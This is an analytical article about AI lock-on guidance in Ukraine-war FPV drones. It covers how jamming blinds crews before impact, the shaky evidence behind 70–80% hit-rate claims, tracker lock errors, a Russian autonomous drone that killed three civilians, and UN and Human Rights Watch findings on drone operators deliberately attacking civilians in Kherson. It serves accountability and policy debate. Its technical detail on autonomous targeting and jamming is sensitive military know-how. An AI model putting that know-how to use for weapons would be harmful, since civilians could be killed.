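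Janusz had both his links, but a Ukrainian pilot called Lipa and his navigator, Bober, lost theirs during an attack near the occupied village of Borysivka. They were using a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, against a warehouse where they believed a Russian drone team was hiding. Bober compared the picture with a digital map and agreed that they had the right building, and Lipa flipped the switch. The connection dropped on the way down, but the drone carried on and exploded against an outside wall. Another drone streamed the hit live, but it was unclear whether the explosion harmed any Russian soldiers.

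If someone had walked out of the warehouse, the crew might have seen it from the second drone, but the Bumblebee would not have received an order to turn away. The crew did see where the Bumblebee hit, but Dmytro Vovchuk, NORDA's chief operating officer, said in 2024 that strikes with his company's software could not always be confirmed visually, according to the Christian Science Monitor.

The New York Times describes a common view among humanitarians and many technologists that a trained person should approve every target and, ideally, be able to abort an individual strike. The person can approve a target before the jamming starts, but aborting the strike requires a working control link when jammers are most likely to have cut it.

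A drone could in theory abort without a link by turning away or flying into open ground whenever it stopped receiving the pilot's signal. None of the published claims for these systems includes such a function. It would let a Russian jammer beside the target cancel every attack, which is what the buyers of lock-on want to prevent. Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones* reports that the TFL-1 works on a "fire-and-forget" principle. DroneXL reports that the newest drone carries out its mission even after losing all communication with the operator. This is the makers' main selling point, but it also means that the crew cannot call off the attack if someone appears beside the target after lock-on.

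The software can give control back in other circumstances. The Fourth Law's TFL-2 module guides a drone that drops a bomb instead of crashing into its target. It tracks the target, calculates the release point and drops the bomb. It returns control to the operator for the flight home only after the release, when the operator can no longer stop the strike.

Ifri, a French think tank, concludes that human operators in Ukraine retain control over lethal decisions while AI performs narrow functions such as terminal guidance. That fairly describes how a TFL-1 attack begins, since a person finds the target and starts the strike, as DroneXL also stresses. But a crew that cannot reverse its decision for the next 20 or 40 seconds has less control than one flying the drone by hand with a good video picture.

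### What the tracker leaves out

A tracker only locates the marked object in the latest picture, and the flight algorithm uses that position to steer. As makers and analysts publicly describe these systems, nothing in this loop counts the people nearby or estimates how far the explosion will reach. The Lupynis-10 can carry up to 4 kg, so the effects will extend beyond the red square.

The tracker also cannot detect whether the reason for the attack still holds. If a soldier climbs out of a truck with his hands up, the tracker stays locked on the truck and the drone continues its attack. If the truck drives into a market, the changed background may make tracking harder, but the software doesn't assess whether the attack is still acceptable. The drone will also continue toward a target that an earlier drone has destroyed, as long as enough of it is left to track.

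A human might have caught some of this before lock-on, but the picture at that distance is often too coarse. For example, if a camera spreads 1,000 pixels over a view 100 degrees wide, each degree gets ten pixels. At 500 metres, a seven-metre truck seen from the side is about eight pixels long, and a person standing next to it is about half a pixel wide and two pixels tall. Enlarging the picture on the pilot's screen adds no detail. Real cameras differ, and a narrower lens would help, but developers run into the same limit. An AI programmer in Ukraine's National Guard, call sign Jack, told Euromaidan Press that detection becomes much less reliable when the target is only a few pixels in size.

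At 50 metres, the person beside the truck would be about six pixels wide and nearly twenty tall, which may be enough to see that someone is there. A drone flying at 80 km/h covers that distance in a little over two seconds. Before impact, the camera captures detail that the pilot lacked when he locked on, but under jamming nobody sees it, and the tracker uses it only to stay on the truck.

A network like ZIR's, which can already identify infantry and civilian cars, might be able to use those last pictures to flag a person or a car that enters the view after lock-on. ZIR presents its software's recognition ability as a way to find targets, and its published claims don't include using it to hold back a strike. CSIS writes that AI can also rank targets by factors such as the threat they pose and how close they are to friendly forces, though its list of factors doesn't mention civilians. It adds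 that systems on Ukrainian battlefields are still mostly limited to basic recognition and tracking.

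## How widely is lock-on used, and what does it gain?

Russia put lock-on into service before Ukraine did. According to ISW, Russian forces first used it in mid to late 2023 on the Lancet-3, a winged attack drone that can circle while its operator looks for a target. Early results were mixed. Combat footage from January 2024 shows a Lancet-3 locking on to an armoured vehicle, then swerving at the last moment and hitting a pile of debris. A month later Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, said Ukraine would soon have an equivalent, and in March 2024 Ukrainian forces demonstrated drones with lock-on.

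Both armies now use lock-on in combat, but neither seems to have published the share of its strikes that rely on it. The best-known estimate is that lock-on raises the success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, but this comes from interviews, not trials.

### From demonstrations to regular use

Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions in 2024, according to CSIS, equal to about one in 200 of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine built that year. More drones than that probably had lock-on, because software companies also sold it directly to drone makers. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, a Reuters report from November 2024, puts NORDA Dynamics' sales alone at more than 15,000 units, with over 10,000 delivered. Those sales equalled less than half a percent of the 4 million drones Ukraine said it could make in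 a year. A deputy defence minister, Kateryna Chernohorenko, said the forces were using such systems in a targeted way in special operations.

In June 2025 ISW concluded that neither army had used AI drones at scale. That judgement covered a range of capabilities, up to swarms of drones that coordinate their own attacks, but ISW also heard doubts about lock-on itself. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had been testing lock-on for almost two years called it "raw". He said it normally worked on winged drones that fly longer distances, but crews struggled to get quadcopters close enough to a target to use it, and FPV cameras could not recognise a target 500 metres away. Russian developers had just announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that steers itself to a target its operator has chosen. Meanwhile both armies were putting much of their effort into fibre-optic drones, which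 were simpler and already worked.

*Game of drones*, by the Warsaw think tank OSW, which studies eastern Europe, said in October 2025 that lock-on still needed more work before wide deployment. Six weeks later, Pavlov and Hunder wrote in the Reuters report on the pilot Mex that Ukraine had introduced dozens of such systems, some of them in thousands of drones, and that Russia had deployed the technology too. Both accounts can be right, because OSW expected Ukraine to make more than 4.5 million drones in 2025, and even 50,000 drones with lock-on would have been only about 1 percent of those.

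In August 2026 the defence ministry said its forces were using more than 70 systems based on AI and machine vision to hit targets (Inshe TV, *Розумна зброя*, 2026). More than 200 companies were making AI drones, and units could choose from 46 AI products on the online market of Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster. The ministry wants every drone at the front to have machine vision and AI. In September it said the number of successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*).

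The ministry did not give the starting number for the tenfold rise, so the increase alone does not show how many strikes use AI guidance. Ukrainian forces logged more than 819,000 video-verified drone strikes in 2025, or about 68,000 a month, according to ministry figures relayed by Gamereactor's *Ukraine says drones now destroy over 80% of enemy targets*. If AI guidance accounted for 0.1% of strikes in January 2026, it would now account for about 1%, but if it started at 3%, it would now account for about 30%. The tenfold rise may also include drones that shoot down other drones. RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* reports that interceptors increasingly rely on the same kind of guidance, and they attack in the air, where there is rarely a bystander beside the target.

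The number of systems is also a poor guide to the number of strikes. 24 Kanal's *ШІ у війні проти Росії* counts more than 300 AI developments registered with Brave1, over four times as many as the forces use. RBC-Ukraine notes that units decide whether to use automatic guidance on a given mission, so a drone with the module may still strike under manual control.

There seems to be no comparable public count for Russia. Its defence minister, Andrei Belousov, said in June 2026 that the armed forces were introducing AI, including for drones (Interfax, *Белоусов заявил о внедрении ИИ в применение дронов*, 2026). Moscow 24's *Белоусов рассказал об активном внедрении ИИ в ПВО* (2026) specifies navigation and image recognition as the applications. Either could be used for lock-on, but both have other uses.

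Ukraine could probably afford to equip all its FPV drones with lock-on modules. OSW expected it to make over 2 million of the drones in 2025. At $50 to $100 each, the modules would cost $100 million to $200 million, roughly 1 percent of the $18.5 billion in that year's state budget for Ukrainian-made drones. Fitting them is harder, because some drones need a digital camera in place of the analogue one, and CSIS reports that adapting the ZIR kit to a new type of drone takes from several weeks to a month. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces fly more than 250 types.

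### What the 70 to 80 percent rests on

CSIS writes that automatic guidance raises the "target engagement success rate" from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent, and that strikes become three to four times more likely to succeed. These claims do not quite match, because going from 20 to 70 percent is a factor of 3.5, but going from 10 to 80 percent is a factor of eight. The baseline is a bigger problem, since published success rates for ordinary drones vary widely.

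| Who supplied the figure | What it describes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian operators, to CSIS | Most small FPV missions | 10–15% |
| The same operators | Missions by highly skilled pilots | 30–50% |
| A Ukrainian official, to Reuters, July 2024 | Hits by most FPV units | 30–50% |
| The same official | Hits by new pilots | As low as 10% |
| Jajcay's own log, 2024–25 | Right target hit, charge exploded | 43% |
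| OSW, 2025 | FPV strikes that destroy the target | 20–40% |
| OSW, citing a 2024 article in Wired | Accuracy of Ukrainian drones | 70% |
| Officers and companies, to CSIS | Drones with automatic guidance | 70–80% |

The operators who spoke to CSIS gave a range of 30 to 50 percent for the best pilots, while the official who spoke to Reuters gave the same range for most units. If the official was right, lock-on would multiply a typical unit's rate by 1.4 to 2.7, which would still be a large gain but much smaller than the headline suggests.

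The two figures being compared may also measure different things. A mission can fail before the pilot sees the target, whereas an "engagement" may begin only when the pilot locks on. If, for example, 60 percent of drones reach lock-on and 75 percent of those hit, the engagement success rate is 75 percent, but only 45 percent of missions succeed. CSIS does not say whether its interviewees were counting missions or engagements.

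It doesn't define a success either. It says that current systems strike within what operators call a "reasonable impact radius", so a drone will probably hit a tank or trench but not necessarily its weakest point. A drone that damages a tank without stopping it could count as a success by that standard but would be a failure by OSW's. The phrase also doesn't specify how far from the marked object a drone can land and still count as a hit.

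CSIS says that several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed on the figures. Their agreement is some evidence, particularly from soldiers, who bear the consequences. But the companies sell these systems and the military wants funding for them, and CSIS doesn't separate the two groups' answers. In 2024, when few such drones were flying, an unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters that the hit rate would be around 80 percent. The later interviewees may have measured something similar, or they may have repeated a number already in circulation.

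Jajcay's log allows a rough check. His team lost 31 percent of its drones to enemy jamming. If lock-on had guided all of them to their targets, and about one in five had then failed to explode, the same rate as for the team's other hits, the team's success rate would have risen from 43 to about 68 percent. Automatic steering might also have prevented some of the misses caused by pilots, which the log doesn't list separately. But no real system rescues every jammed drone, and some of these drones may have been jammed before their pilots could see a target. For a crew like his, 70 percent therefore looks more like an upper limit than an average.

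### The nearest thing to a controlled test

The defence ministry and Brave1 described a test in September 2026 as the first large-scale test of automatic guidance under a single scenario and clear criteria. Seven companies entered multirotor drones of more than 10 inches that could carry at least 2 kg. Each drone had to fly 2 km, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six of the seven passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase.

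The result is progress since May 2025, when the manufacturer cited by ISW said that FPV cameras could not recognise a target at that distance. It is a weak measure of the hit rate because the test involved at most 21 flights. A system that hits 75 percent of the time would pass such a test about 84 percent of the time. If all seven systems were that accurate, six or more would pass in about 70 percent of such tests. That share falls to about 23 percent if they all hit 60 percent of the time, and to about 6 percent if they all hit 50 percent of the time. The result makes a 50 percent hit rate unlikely but can't distinguish well between 60 and 80 percent.

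The ministry's description doesn't mention jamming, other vehicles or people near the target, and no pilots flew the same course by hand for comparison. Ukrinform's *New-generation Ukrainian FPV drones tested at proving ground* describes a separate test in 2026, in which drones from eight manufacturers flew up to 25 km and hit targets under several kinds of electronic warfare, but it does not describe this as a test of lock-on. To measure what lock-on adds, the ministry would need to have the same pilots attack the same targets under jamming, with the function sometimes on and sometimes off. The drones are cheap, so this would cost little, but the results might be too useful to Russia for Ukraine to publish.

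### What else crews get from it

Jamming is the main reason crews use lock-on, but it can also help when their links hold. For example, CSIS notes that signal delay alone may make automatic steering necessary to hit a fast vehicle.

CSIS also reports that units using lock-on can often achieve their objective with one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This is not separate evidence for the higher success rate, because a rate of 11 to 12.5 percent implies eight or nine drones per hit, and a rate of 70 to 80 percent implies one or two. At the 30 to 50 percent that the official gave for most units, a crew would need two or three ordinary drones per hit on average.

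Even a small improvement can pay for itself, however. A crew that hits 40 percent of the time uses 2.5 drones per hit. If a module raised that rate to 50 percent, the crew would use two drones and two modules per hit, which is cheaper as long as the module costs less than a quarter as much as the drone. At 75 percent, the module could cost almost as much as the drone and still save money. Commanders can therefore have good reason to buy lock-on even if they doubt the figures its makers quote. Fewer launches also give the enemy less chance to find the crew.

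Lock-on also shortens pilot training. Steering an FPV drone into a moving target takes many hours of practice, but a Ukrainian instructor told CSIS that soldiers can learn the automatic functions within hours or even minutes, and CSIS gives a range of 30 minutes to a day. Lock-on removes the need to master the hardest few seconds of flight, though a day of training doesn't make a complete FPV pilot. New pilots, whose hit rate the official put as low as 10 percent, probably gain the most. They are also likely to have the least practice at telling a military truck from a civilian one.

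Ukraine badly needs drone pilots because it is short of soldiers. Russia's forces are much larger, and CSIS calls replacing soldiers in direct combat with unmanned systems an existential necessity for Ukraine. According to military sources cited by OSW, about a dozen operators with enough drones can hold several kilometres of front that previously took dozens of soldiers in trenches. This advantage comes from drones in general, but it depends on finding enough people who can fly them well, which lock-on makes easier.

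Ukrainian drone units earn points for verified strikes and can spend them on new drones and electronic warfare equipment through the Brave1 market, Gamereactor reports. A higher hit rate therefore brings a unit more equipment as well as more destroyed targets. Verification relies on video, so a crew that expects to lose the attack drone's video feed has a reason to keep a reconnaissance drone filming the target until impact.

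## What can go wrong between the loss of the picture and the impact?

In one of the first Ukrainian combat videos of lock-on, a drone locks on to a target, loses its connection because of Russian jamming and hits the target anyway. Serhii Sternenko, a volunteer who raises money for drones, published the footage from soldiers of two mechanised brigades, according to Militarnyi's *FPV drones with autonomous guidance system emerge in Ukraine*. The crew succeeded, but for some seconds between the jamming and the hit, nobody could have called the drone off.

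An attack can go wrong in two ways after the operator loses the picture. Someone can enter the danger area while the drone stays on the right target, or the lock can jump to a different object. The first can happen even when the drone works correctly, and simple arithmetic shows how easily. The evidence on jumping locks is less complete and comes mostly from video clips and people who build the systems.

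### How long is the crew blind?

The blind interval t is the distance d that the drone still has to fly when the picture fails, divided by its speed v:

t = d ÷ v

The published top speed of the Lupynis-10 is 80 km/h, or about 22 metres per second. A dive may add a little, so 25 metres per second is a reasonable round figure. A slower drone would leave its crew without a picture for longer.

| Where the picture fails | Blind interval | A walker (1.4 m/s) covers | A cyclist (15 km/h) covers | A car (36 km/h) covers |
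|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m from the target | 4 s | 6 m | 17 m | 40 m |
| 300 m, the edge of a strong trench jammer's bubble | 12 s | 17 m | 50 m | 120 m |
| 500 m, the most the TFL-1 flew alone in 2025 | 20 s | 28 m | 83 m | 200 m |
| 1 km, the TFL-1's published lock-on range in 2026 | 40 s | 56 m | 167 m | 400 m |

A longer lock-on range doesn't by itself make the crew blind for longer. If a pilot locks on from 1 km and the target's jammer reaches 250 metres, he keeps his links for the first 30 seconds and loses them only for the last ten. The crew is blind for nearly all 40 seconds if a stronger jammer or a hill cuts the connection soon after lock-on.

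Many blind intervals may be shorter than 12 seconds. A Ukrainian operator told Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko, in *Robot war is delayed*, that lock-on is weak against electronic warfare because a heavily jammed drone never gets near the target. The operator found it useful when hills or the horizon block the signal. A drone 20 km from a pilot at ground level drops below the radio horizon at a height of about 24 metres. If it is descending at ten degrees, it then has about 140 metres left to fly, which takes five to six seconds.

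The table also applies when a jammer blocks only the commands, because a crew that sees a cyclist approaching still can't turn the drone away.

### Who can reach the target in that time

How much these distances matter depends on how far the explosion reaches. Makers of FPV drones don't seem to publish a danger radius for their payloads, but a hand grenade offers a rough comparison. The M67 grenade usually causes casualties within 15 metres, according to US Army manuals, though a few fragments fly much further. It weighs about 400 grams, while the drones in the Ukrainian defence ministry's September 2026 test had to carry at least 2 kg. A heavier payload doesn't always have a larger danger radius, because anti-tank charges drive much of their force forwards into the armour. For a payload built to throw fragments, the radius is probably at least 15 metres.

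A person walking covers 17 metres in 12 seconds, so someone who was safely outside the radius when the picture failed can be next to the truck when the drone hits it.

To rule this out, the pilot would have to see that a larger circle was empty, with a radius equal to the danger radius plus the distance someone could travel during the blind interval. If the picture fails at 300 metres, that radius is 32 metres for walkers and 135 metres for cars. If it fails at 1 km, the radius is 71 metres for walkers and 415 metres for cars. A wide-angle camera can fit the smaller circles into its view, since at 300 metres a view 100 degrees wide takes in about 700 metres of ground. But at ten pixels per degree, as in the earlier example, a person at that distance is about one pixel wide and three tall. The pilot may therefore be able to see that no car is coming, but not whether someone is walking along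 the hedge.

How often a newcomer arrives depends mostly on the place. If two people an hour enter the danger area at random moments, as they might on a track near the front, the chance that one arrives during a 12-second blind interval is about 0.7 percent, or one strike in 150. For a 40-second interval it is about 2 percent. On a village street where 60 people an hour pass the target, the chance rises to 18 percent for the shorter interval and 49 percent for the longer one. These rates are illustrative, because nobody publishes counts of how many people pass through the places where drones strike. They suggest that a crew on an empty front could strike for months before anyone entered the danger area during a blind interval, but that in a town this could happen quickly.

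People also walk out of danger, but a careful pilot locks on only when the area looks empty, so any change after that is for the worse. A pilot who locks on while someone is beside the target, hoping the person will move away, is taking a different kind of risk.

Civilians also change how they move when they hear a drone. Kramer (2026), in the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, describes a 19-year-old student who ran from a Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia and did not get away. A person running at 4 metres per second covers 48 metres in 12 seconds. They may well run for cover, and the nearest cover may be the building or parked truck that the drone is about to hit.

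### How late could a crew with a picture still turn away?

An estimate of jamming's effect should exclude the seconds in which a crew with a perfect picture couldn't have reacted either. CSIS mentions a signal delay of two to three seconds, which at 25 metres per second would by itself rule out any reaction over the last 50 to 75 metres.

That delay is probably unusual, and CSIS gives no measurement for it, but even with a good connection a pilot can't steer away in about the last 70 metres. He needs perhaps a second to notice a child, understand what he is seeing and move the stick. A drone that can accelerate sideways at about the strength of gravity then needs 1.7 seconds to shift its path by 15 metres. With a tenth of a second of delay, that makes 2.8 seconds, or 70 metres. With a delay of two to three seconds, he couldn't steer away in the last 120 to 140 metres.

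This doesn't conflict with the Underdog test. The pilot was able to turn away almost at the windscreen because he only had to miss the car by a metre or two.

When jamming starts 300 metres from the target, the crew loses the picture for 12 seconds, of which about nine would have been useful. Over those nine seconds, a person standing beside the truck would grow from about three pixels tall to about 14. A pilot with a working picture might start to recognise a human being, but probably late, with little time left to act. The final look is therefore worth less than its length suggests, but it is the only part of the flight in which anyone could have seen that person.

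After lock-on, an operator who wants to turn the drone away also needs a way to take back control. Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko write that a drone carrying the VGI-9 module is advertised as having a quick switch to manual control. A VGI-9 crew with a working link may therefore be able to abandon a locked attack, although CSIS's account of the system mentions only small corrections.

### When the lock moves to something else

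Many trackers keep an image of the marked object as a template, score the possible matches in each new picture and follow the one with the highest score, as Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) explain in *FlyTrap*, a study of the security of drones that follow people. If a truck disappears behind trees or smoke, the highest score may belong to another truck or to a shadow. Software can reject weak matches, but the makers' published claims don't explain what an armed drone would then do in mid-dive. Xie and colleagues also showed in physical tests that someone can deliberately mislead the trackers on three commercial drones. The tests prove that a tracker can give a wrong match a high score, but they don't show how often this happens by accident.

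In the best-known accident, a Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle in January 2024 and hit a pile of debris. SOFX's *Advancements in autonomous warfare show Russian kamikaze drone targeting with AI*, a digest of other outlets' reports, reports that the lock shifted from the vehicle to the debris. The clip of the strike is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn’t* points out that a box around a target on the operator's screen may only be highlighting it for him, and that video can't show whether the software was steering. If the operator was flying by hand, hitting the debris was his mistake or the result of a bad connection.

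Later events make a software fault more likely. In February 2024 the journalist David Hambling noticed that the "target locked" message and the box had disappeared from about two weeks of Lancet videos, and he concluded that the Russians had released the feature too early and withdrawn it. Three drone specialists told Breaking Defense that this was plausible or probable, though none could confirm it. According to SOFX, later footage showed the names of vehicle types in place of the old message. The manufacturer, ZALA, had apparently changed the software and perhaps fixed the problem. The public has seen only the videos that Russian units chose to release.

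The main source on Ukrainian systems is the drone manufacturer who called lock-on "raw" in May 2025. He told Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko that homing does not cope well with moving targets, which conflicts with makers' claims of 64 and 80 km/h. According to CSIS, moving targets are hard for human pilots because a target crossing the drone's path forces constant corrections, and a head-on approach leaves little time for them. Software faces the same geometry but reacts faster. By September 2026, six of seven companies could hit a moving vehicle from 500 metres in the ministry's test, so the problem has probably eased, at least for a single vehicle with nothing similar nearby. A column of trucks, or a truck overtaking a bus, would be a harder test.

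Accounts also differ on how far away a drone can recognise a target. The same manufacturer said FPV cameras were not good enough at 500 metres. CSIS reports that recognition ranges have grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat and up to 2 km in the best conditions. The two claims are compatible if they describe different cameras. The truck that was eight pixels long at 500 metres in the earlier example would be two pixels long at 2 km, too few for any software to do much with. A camera that spreads the same 1,000 pixels over 25 degrees instead of 100 would show the truck as eight pixels long at 2 km, the same as the cheaper camera at 500 metres.

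But the narrower view increases the risk to bystanders. At 300 metres it covers only about 130 metres of ground, less than half the width of the circle that would have to be free of cars. A crew that narrows the view to lock on from farther away sees the target in more detail but less of its surroundings, unless the drone also carries a second, wider camera.

Manufacturers are working to improve target locks. DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) reports that The Fourth Law's modules follow a target through shadow and tree cover instead of holding on to a patch of pixels. The evidence is preliminary data from one brigade, and it covers only hits, so it doesn't show where the misses went. Sources told Euromaidan Press that many Ukrainians, and even Russians, are uneasy about autonomous weapons, especially if false positives could lead to friendly fire.

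When a lock jumps, the harm depends on what is near the target. On a battlefield, the next best match for a tank may well be a wreck, a bush or a heap of rubble, as in the Lancet's case. If the target is a van on a road that civilians also use, the next best match is another van, which may be civilian. The software can't weigh that difference. Military analyst Oleksii Hetman says in *Without GPS and constant communication*, published by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, that it does not "understand" the situation as an operator does.

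For civilian safety, a person arriving at the target after the picture is lost is probably a bigger worry than a lock error. Makers can reduce lock errors with better cameras and software, and they have good reason to, since a drone that hits rubble is wasted. But a better tracker doesn't protect someone who walks up to the correct truck. ZIR's maker claims a precision of about 90 cm, which would make the drone more likely to explode where that person is standing.

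### A crashing drone and an artillery shell

A jammed drone without lock-on falls, or flies on for a while out of control. One that loses control 50 metres up at 25 metres per second hits the ground a little over three seconds later, up to 80 metres further on. It may or may not explode.

Suppose a drone without lock-on loses its picture and is equally likely to come down anywhere within 100 metres of the target. The chance that it lands within 15 metres of a particular person in that circle is about 2 percent. With lock-on and a hit rate of 75 percent, someone right beside the target faces a risk of about 75 percent, while the risk to someone 60 metres away is almost zero unless the lock fails. If people were spread evenly over the area, the average number near the explosion would be the same in both cases. Lock-on therefore lowers the risk to civilians who live near a target but raises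 it for anyone right beside it. It also takes fewer drones per hit, so fewer come down in gardens.

In August 2026 debris from Ukrainian drones killed six people and wounded 40 in Arkhipo-Osipovka, a small town on Russia's Black Sea coast, according to the regional governor, quoted by the Associated Press in PBS's *Russia blasts Zaporizhzhia with glide bombs while Ukrainian drones kill 9* (2026). The report doesn't identify what brought the drones down. Drones that reach that coast are also likely to be much larger than an FPV drone, so the case shows only that a weapon can do harm without reaching its target.

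Artillery is the more awkward comparison for critics of lock-on. A 155 mm shell takes roughly a minute to fly 20 km, and nobody can call it back. In that time a person can walk 84 metres and a car can travel 600. The shell's explosive alone weighs more than an FPV drone's entire payload, and an unguided shell may land tens of metres from its target, or much further. Armies have fired shells this way for more than a century. Judged only by what can happen after the last human decision, a locked-on drone that flies for 12 seconds after the operator loses the picture is much safer.

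Kramer reports that some experts go further and argue that future weapons should be required to have AI, because such weapons could make decisions just before they strike, even if imperfectly, while a shell can't. But the argument holds only if the software can hold back when it detects a civilian, and the makers of today's trackers don't claim that theirs can.

Whether lock-on makes civilians safer depends on what the crew would have done without it. A commander who sends a locked-on drone instead of a shell probably reduces the danger to people nearby. If the drone replaces one that a pilot would have flown by hand with a good picture, civilians lose a few seconds of protection but perhaps benefit from better aim. In other cases, there would have been no attack without lock-on. Jajcay's team refused sorties when it expected jamming, and many of the drones it did send into jamming never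 arrived. Before lock-on, jamming usually stopped the weapon as well as cutting off the crew's view. Now the weapon arrives anyway, so some attacks that jamming would once have prevented go ahead with nobody watching. Their number depends on how often crews use lock-on to reach targets they would otherwise have left alone, and there seem to be no public figures on this.

### Has a locked-on drone killed a civilian?

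No published investigation seems to have traced a civilian death to a drone whose pilot locked it on to a target and then lost the picture. The nearest documented case is the attack in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, when a small Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station and killed the student and two men, aged 41 and 48.

According to Ukrainian officers and experts, operators had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, where the software was to pick the exact target, most likely propane tanks. So no pilot had marked the target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded there. An obstacle between the drone and its target is a third kind of failure, in addition to a newcomer and a jumping lock. A locked-on FPV drone could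 fail in the same way.

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) adds that experts believe these are the first people Russia has killed without a human in the loop. The finding rests on several clues described in Meduza's *NYT* (2026). The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside the drones. The one from the attack was unencrypted, so they could examine its terrain images and the code for the objects it was trained to recognise.

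Together this is fairly strong evidence that no pilot was flying the drone, but it all comes from officials and experts in Ukraine, a party to the war. The New York Times photographed the computers inside two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed what they were, but Meduza notes that the wreckage of the fatal drone doesn't appear in the article. The case is also of little use for judging how losing the picture before impact affects a careful crew. Local air defence officials say Russia was aiming these drones at petrol stations and recruitment centres, so civilians were in danger from launch.

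An investigator would find it much harder to prove the same thing about an ordinary drone with lock-on. That drone has antennas because a pilot flies it most of the way. A module in the wreckage would show that the drone could steer itself, but not that it was doing so, since crews decide on each mission whether to use lock-on. CSIS reports that Ukrainian developers encrypt their software to stop Russia from copying it, which would also keep investigators from using it to learn how a strike went wrong. The investigator would still have to establish when the links failed. The best record of that is the crew's video, which ends in static and belongs to the army that carried out the strike.

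The crew may not know what happened either. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who heads the Ukrainian company Aero Center, described a 2024 test in which ten quadcopters attacked autonomously without a live video link, according to the news aggregator Particle News' *Ukrainian maker says fully autonomous drones killed soldiers in 2024 test*. Later reconnaissance found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers and a truck. This is a second-hand report of the maker's own account, and the drones found their own targets, but a crew that loses its picture after lock-on is in much the same position. It has to rely on what another drone films during or after the strike. Later footage can show a body next to a truck, but not whether that person was already there when the pilot locked on.

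## Have crews with a clear picture spared civilians?

The case for the final look depends on pilots turning away when they see a civilian. Kherson, a city in southern Ukraine, is probably the best-documented test of whether they do, and many times they did not. Russian forces left the city in November 2022 for the opposite bank of the Dnipro River, a few kilometres away. From mid-2024 their drone pilots, who had a working and often very good picture, attacked people on foot, on bicycles, and in cars, buses and ambulances.

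### Three investigations

The broadest study cited here, *Deadly Drones* (2025) by the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine (HRMMU), analysed 3,030 civilian casualties from short-range drones between February 2022 and April 2025, including 395 deaths. Russian attacks on Ukrainian-held territory caused 89 percent of these casualties. Kherson region accounted for 62 percent of the casualties from those attacks, with 179 people killed and 1,481 injured.

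Two other reports cover only the Kherson region. *They are hunting us* (2025) covers Kherson city and 16 other places along more than 100 km of the river. It is by the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, a separate body that the UN Human Rights Council set up to investigate crimes in the war. Human Rights Watch's *Hunted From Above* (2025) covers two riverside areas, Antonivka and Dniprovskyi.

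| | *Deadly Drones* | Commission of Inquiry | Human Rights Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| People interviewed | Survivors, witnesses, medical staff and officials; no total published | 91 | 59, including 36 survivors and witnesses |
| Drone videos | Over 100 reviewed and geolocated | Over 300 examined, 124 geolocated | 83 from Telegram analysed |
| Scale of the harm | 3,030 verified casualties | Almost 150 deaths, by official Ukrainian counts | At least 45 strikes that appeared deliberate |

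Geolocating a video means finding the exact place it shows, usually by matching landmarks with satellite images. Human Rights Watch also estimated the time of day from shadows and checked that clips had not appeared online earlier. In eight cases it matched a witness's account to footage from the attacking drone. In October 2025 the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine (2025) reported the same pattern of attacks along 300 km of the river.

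The three investigations overlap, so they aren't independent confirmations. The Commission and Human Rights Watch almost certainly describe the same 23-year-old woman, who was injured by a drone while cycling from Antonivka towards Kherson in September 2024. Both also seem to have relied heavily on the same Telegram channel, which had about 50,000 followers. The interviews are a stronger check because survivors could confirm or contradict the videos.

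The teams' conclusions also differed in strength. HRMMU found that operators routinely attacked civilians, and that in some areas the attacks were consistent with a policy of targeting any vehicle or person. Human Rights Watch wrote of "apparent" crimes against humanity. The Commission went furthest, concluding that Russian forces had committed war crimes and the crime against humanity of murder.

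### What the pilots could see

On 8 October 2024 a 68-year-old man was driving home from buying vegetables in Antonivka with his wife when he noticed a drone following the car. He stopped and got out. He told HRMMU that he pulled at his grey hair to show his age, then raised his hands to show that he was unarmed. The operator dropped a shell on him, and he survived with injuries.

Some crews used the clear picture to do more harm. According to the Commission of Inquiry, some operators waited for a car to stop and its passengers to open the doors before dropping the explosive, which probably made the blast deadlier. HRMMU reviewed footage of drones following buses on their regular routes and dropping munitions through the roof ventilation window, so the pilots could see that they were attacking buses.

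The pilots also had time to change their minds. One drone followed a couple's van for 500 metres before killing the husband, who was driving. Footage shows the drone that attacked the 23-year-old cyclist tracking her for at least 13 seconds, so its crew had all that time to look and still attacked. A strong trench jammer could blind a crew for about that long before impact.

HRMMU also found that about two-thirds of the civilians killed or injured by short-range drones were men, compared with 50 to 55 percent for other weapons in Kherson region. This suggests that operators may assume men are soldiers without checking. Men may also spend more time outdoors or driving near the front, where a drone is more likely to hit them than a shell is to hit someone at home. However, people over 60 made up 34 percent of the drone casualties but only 25 percent of the population, which is hard to explain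 if crews were trying to pick out soldiers.

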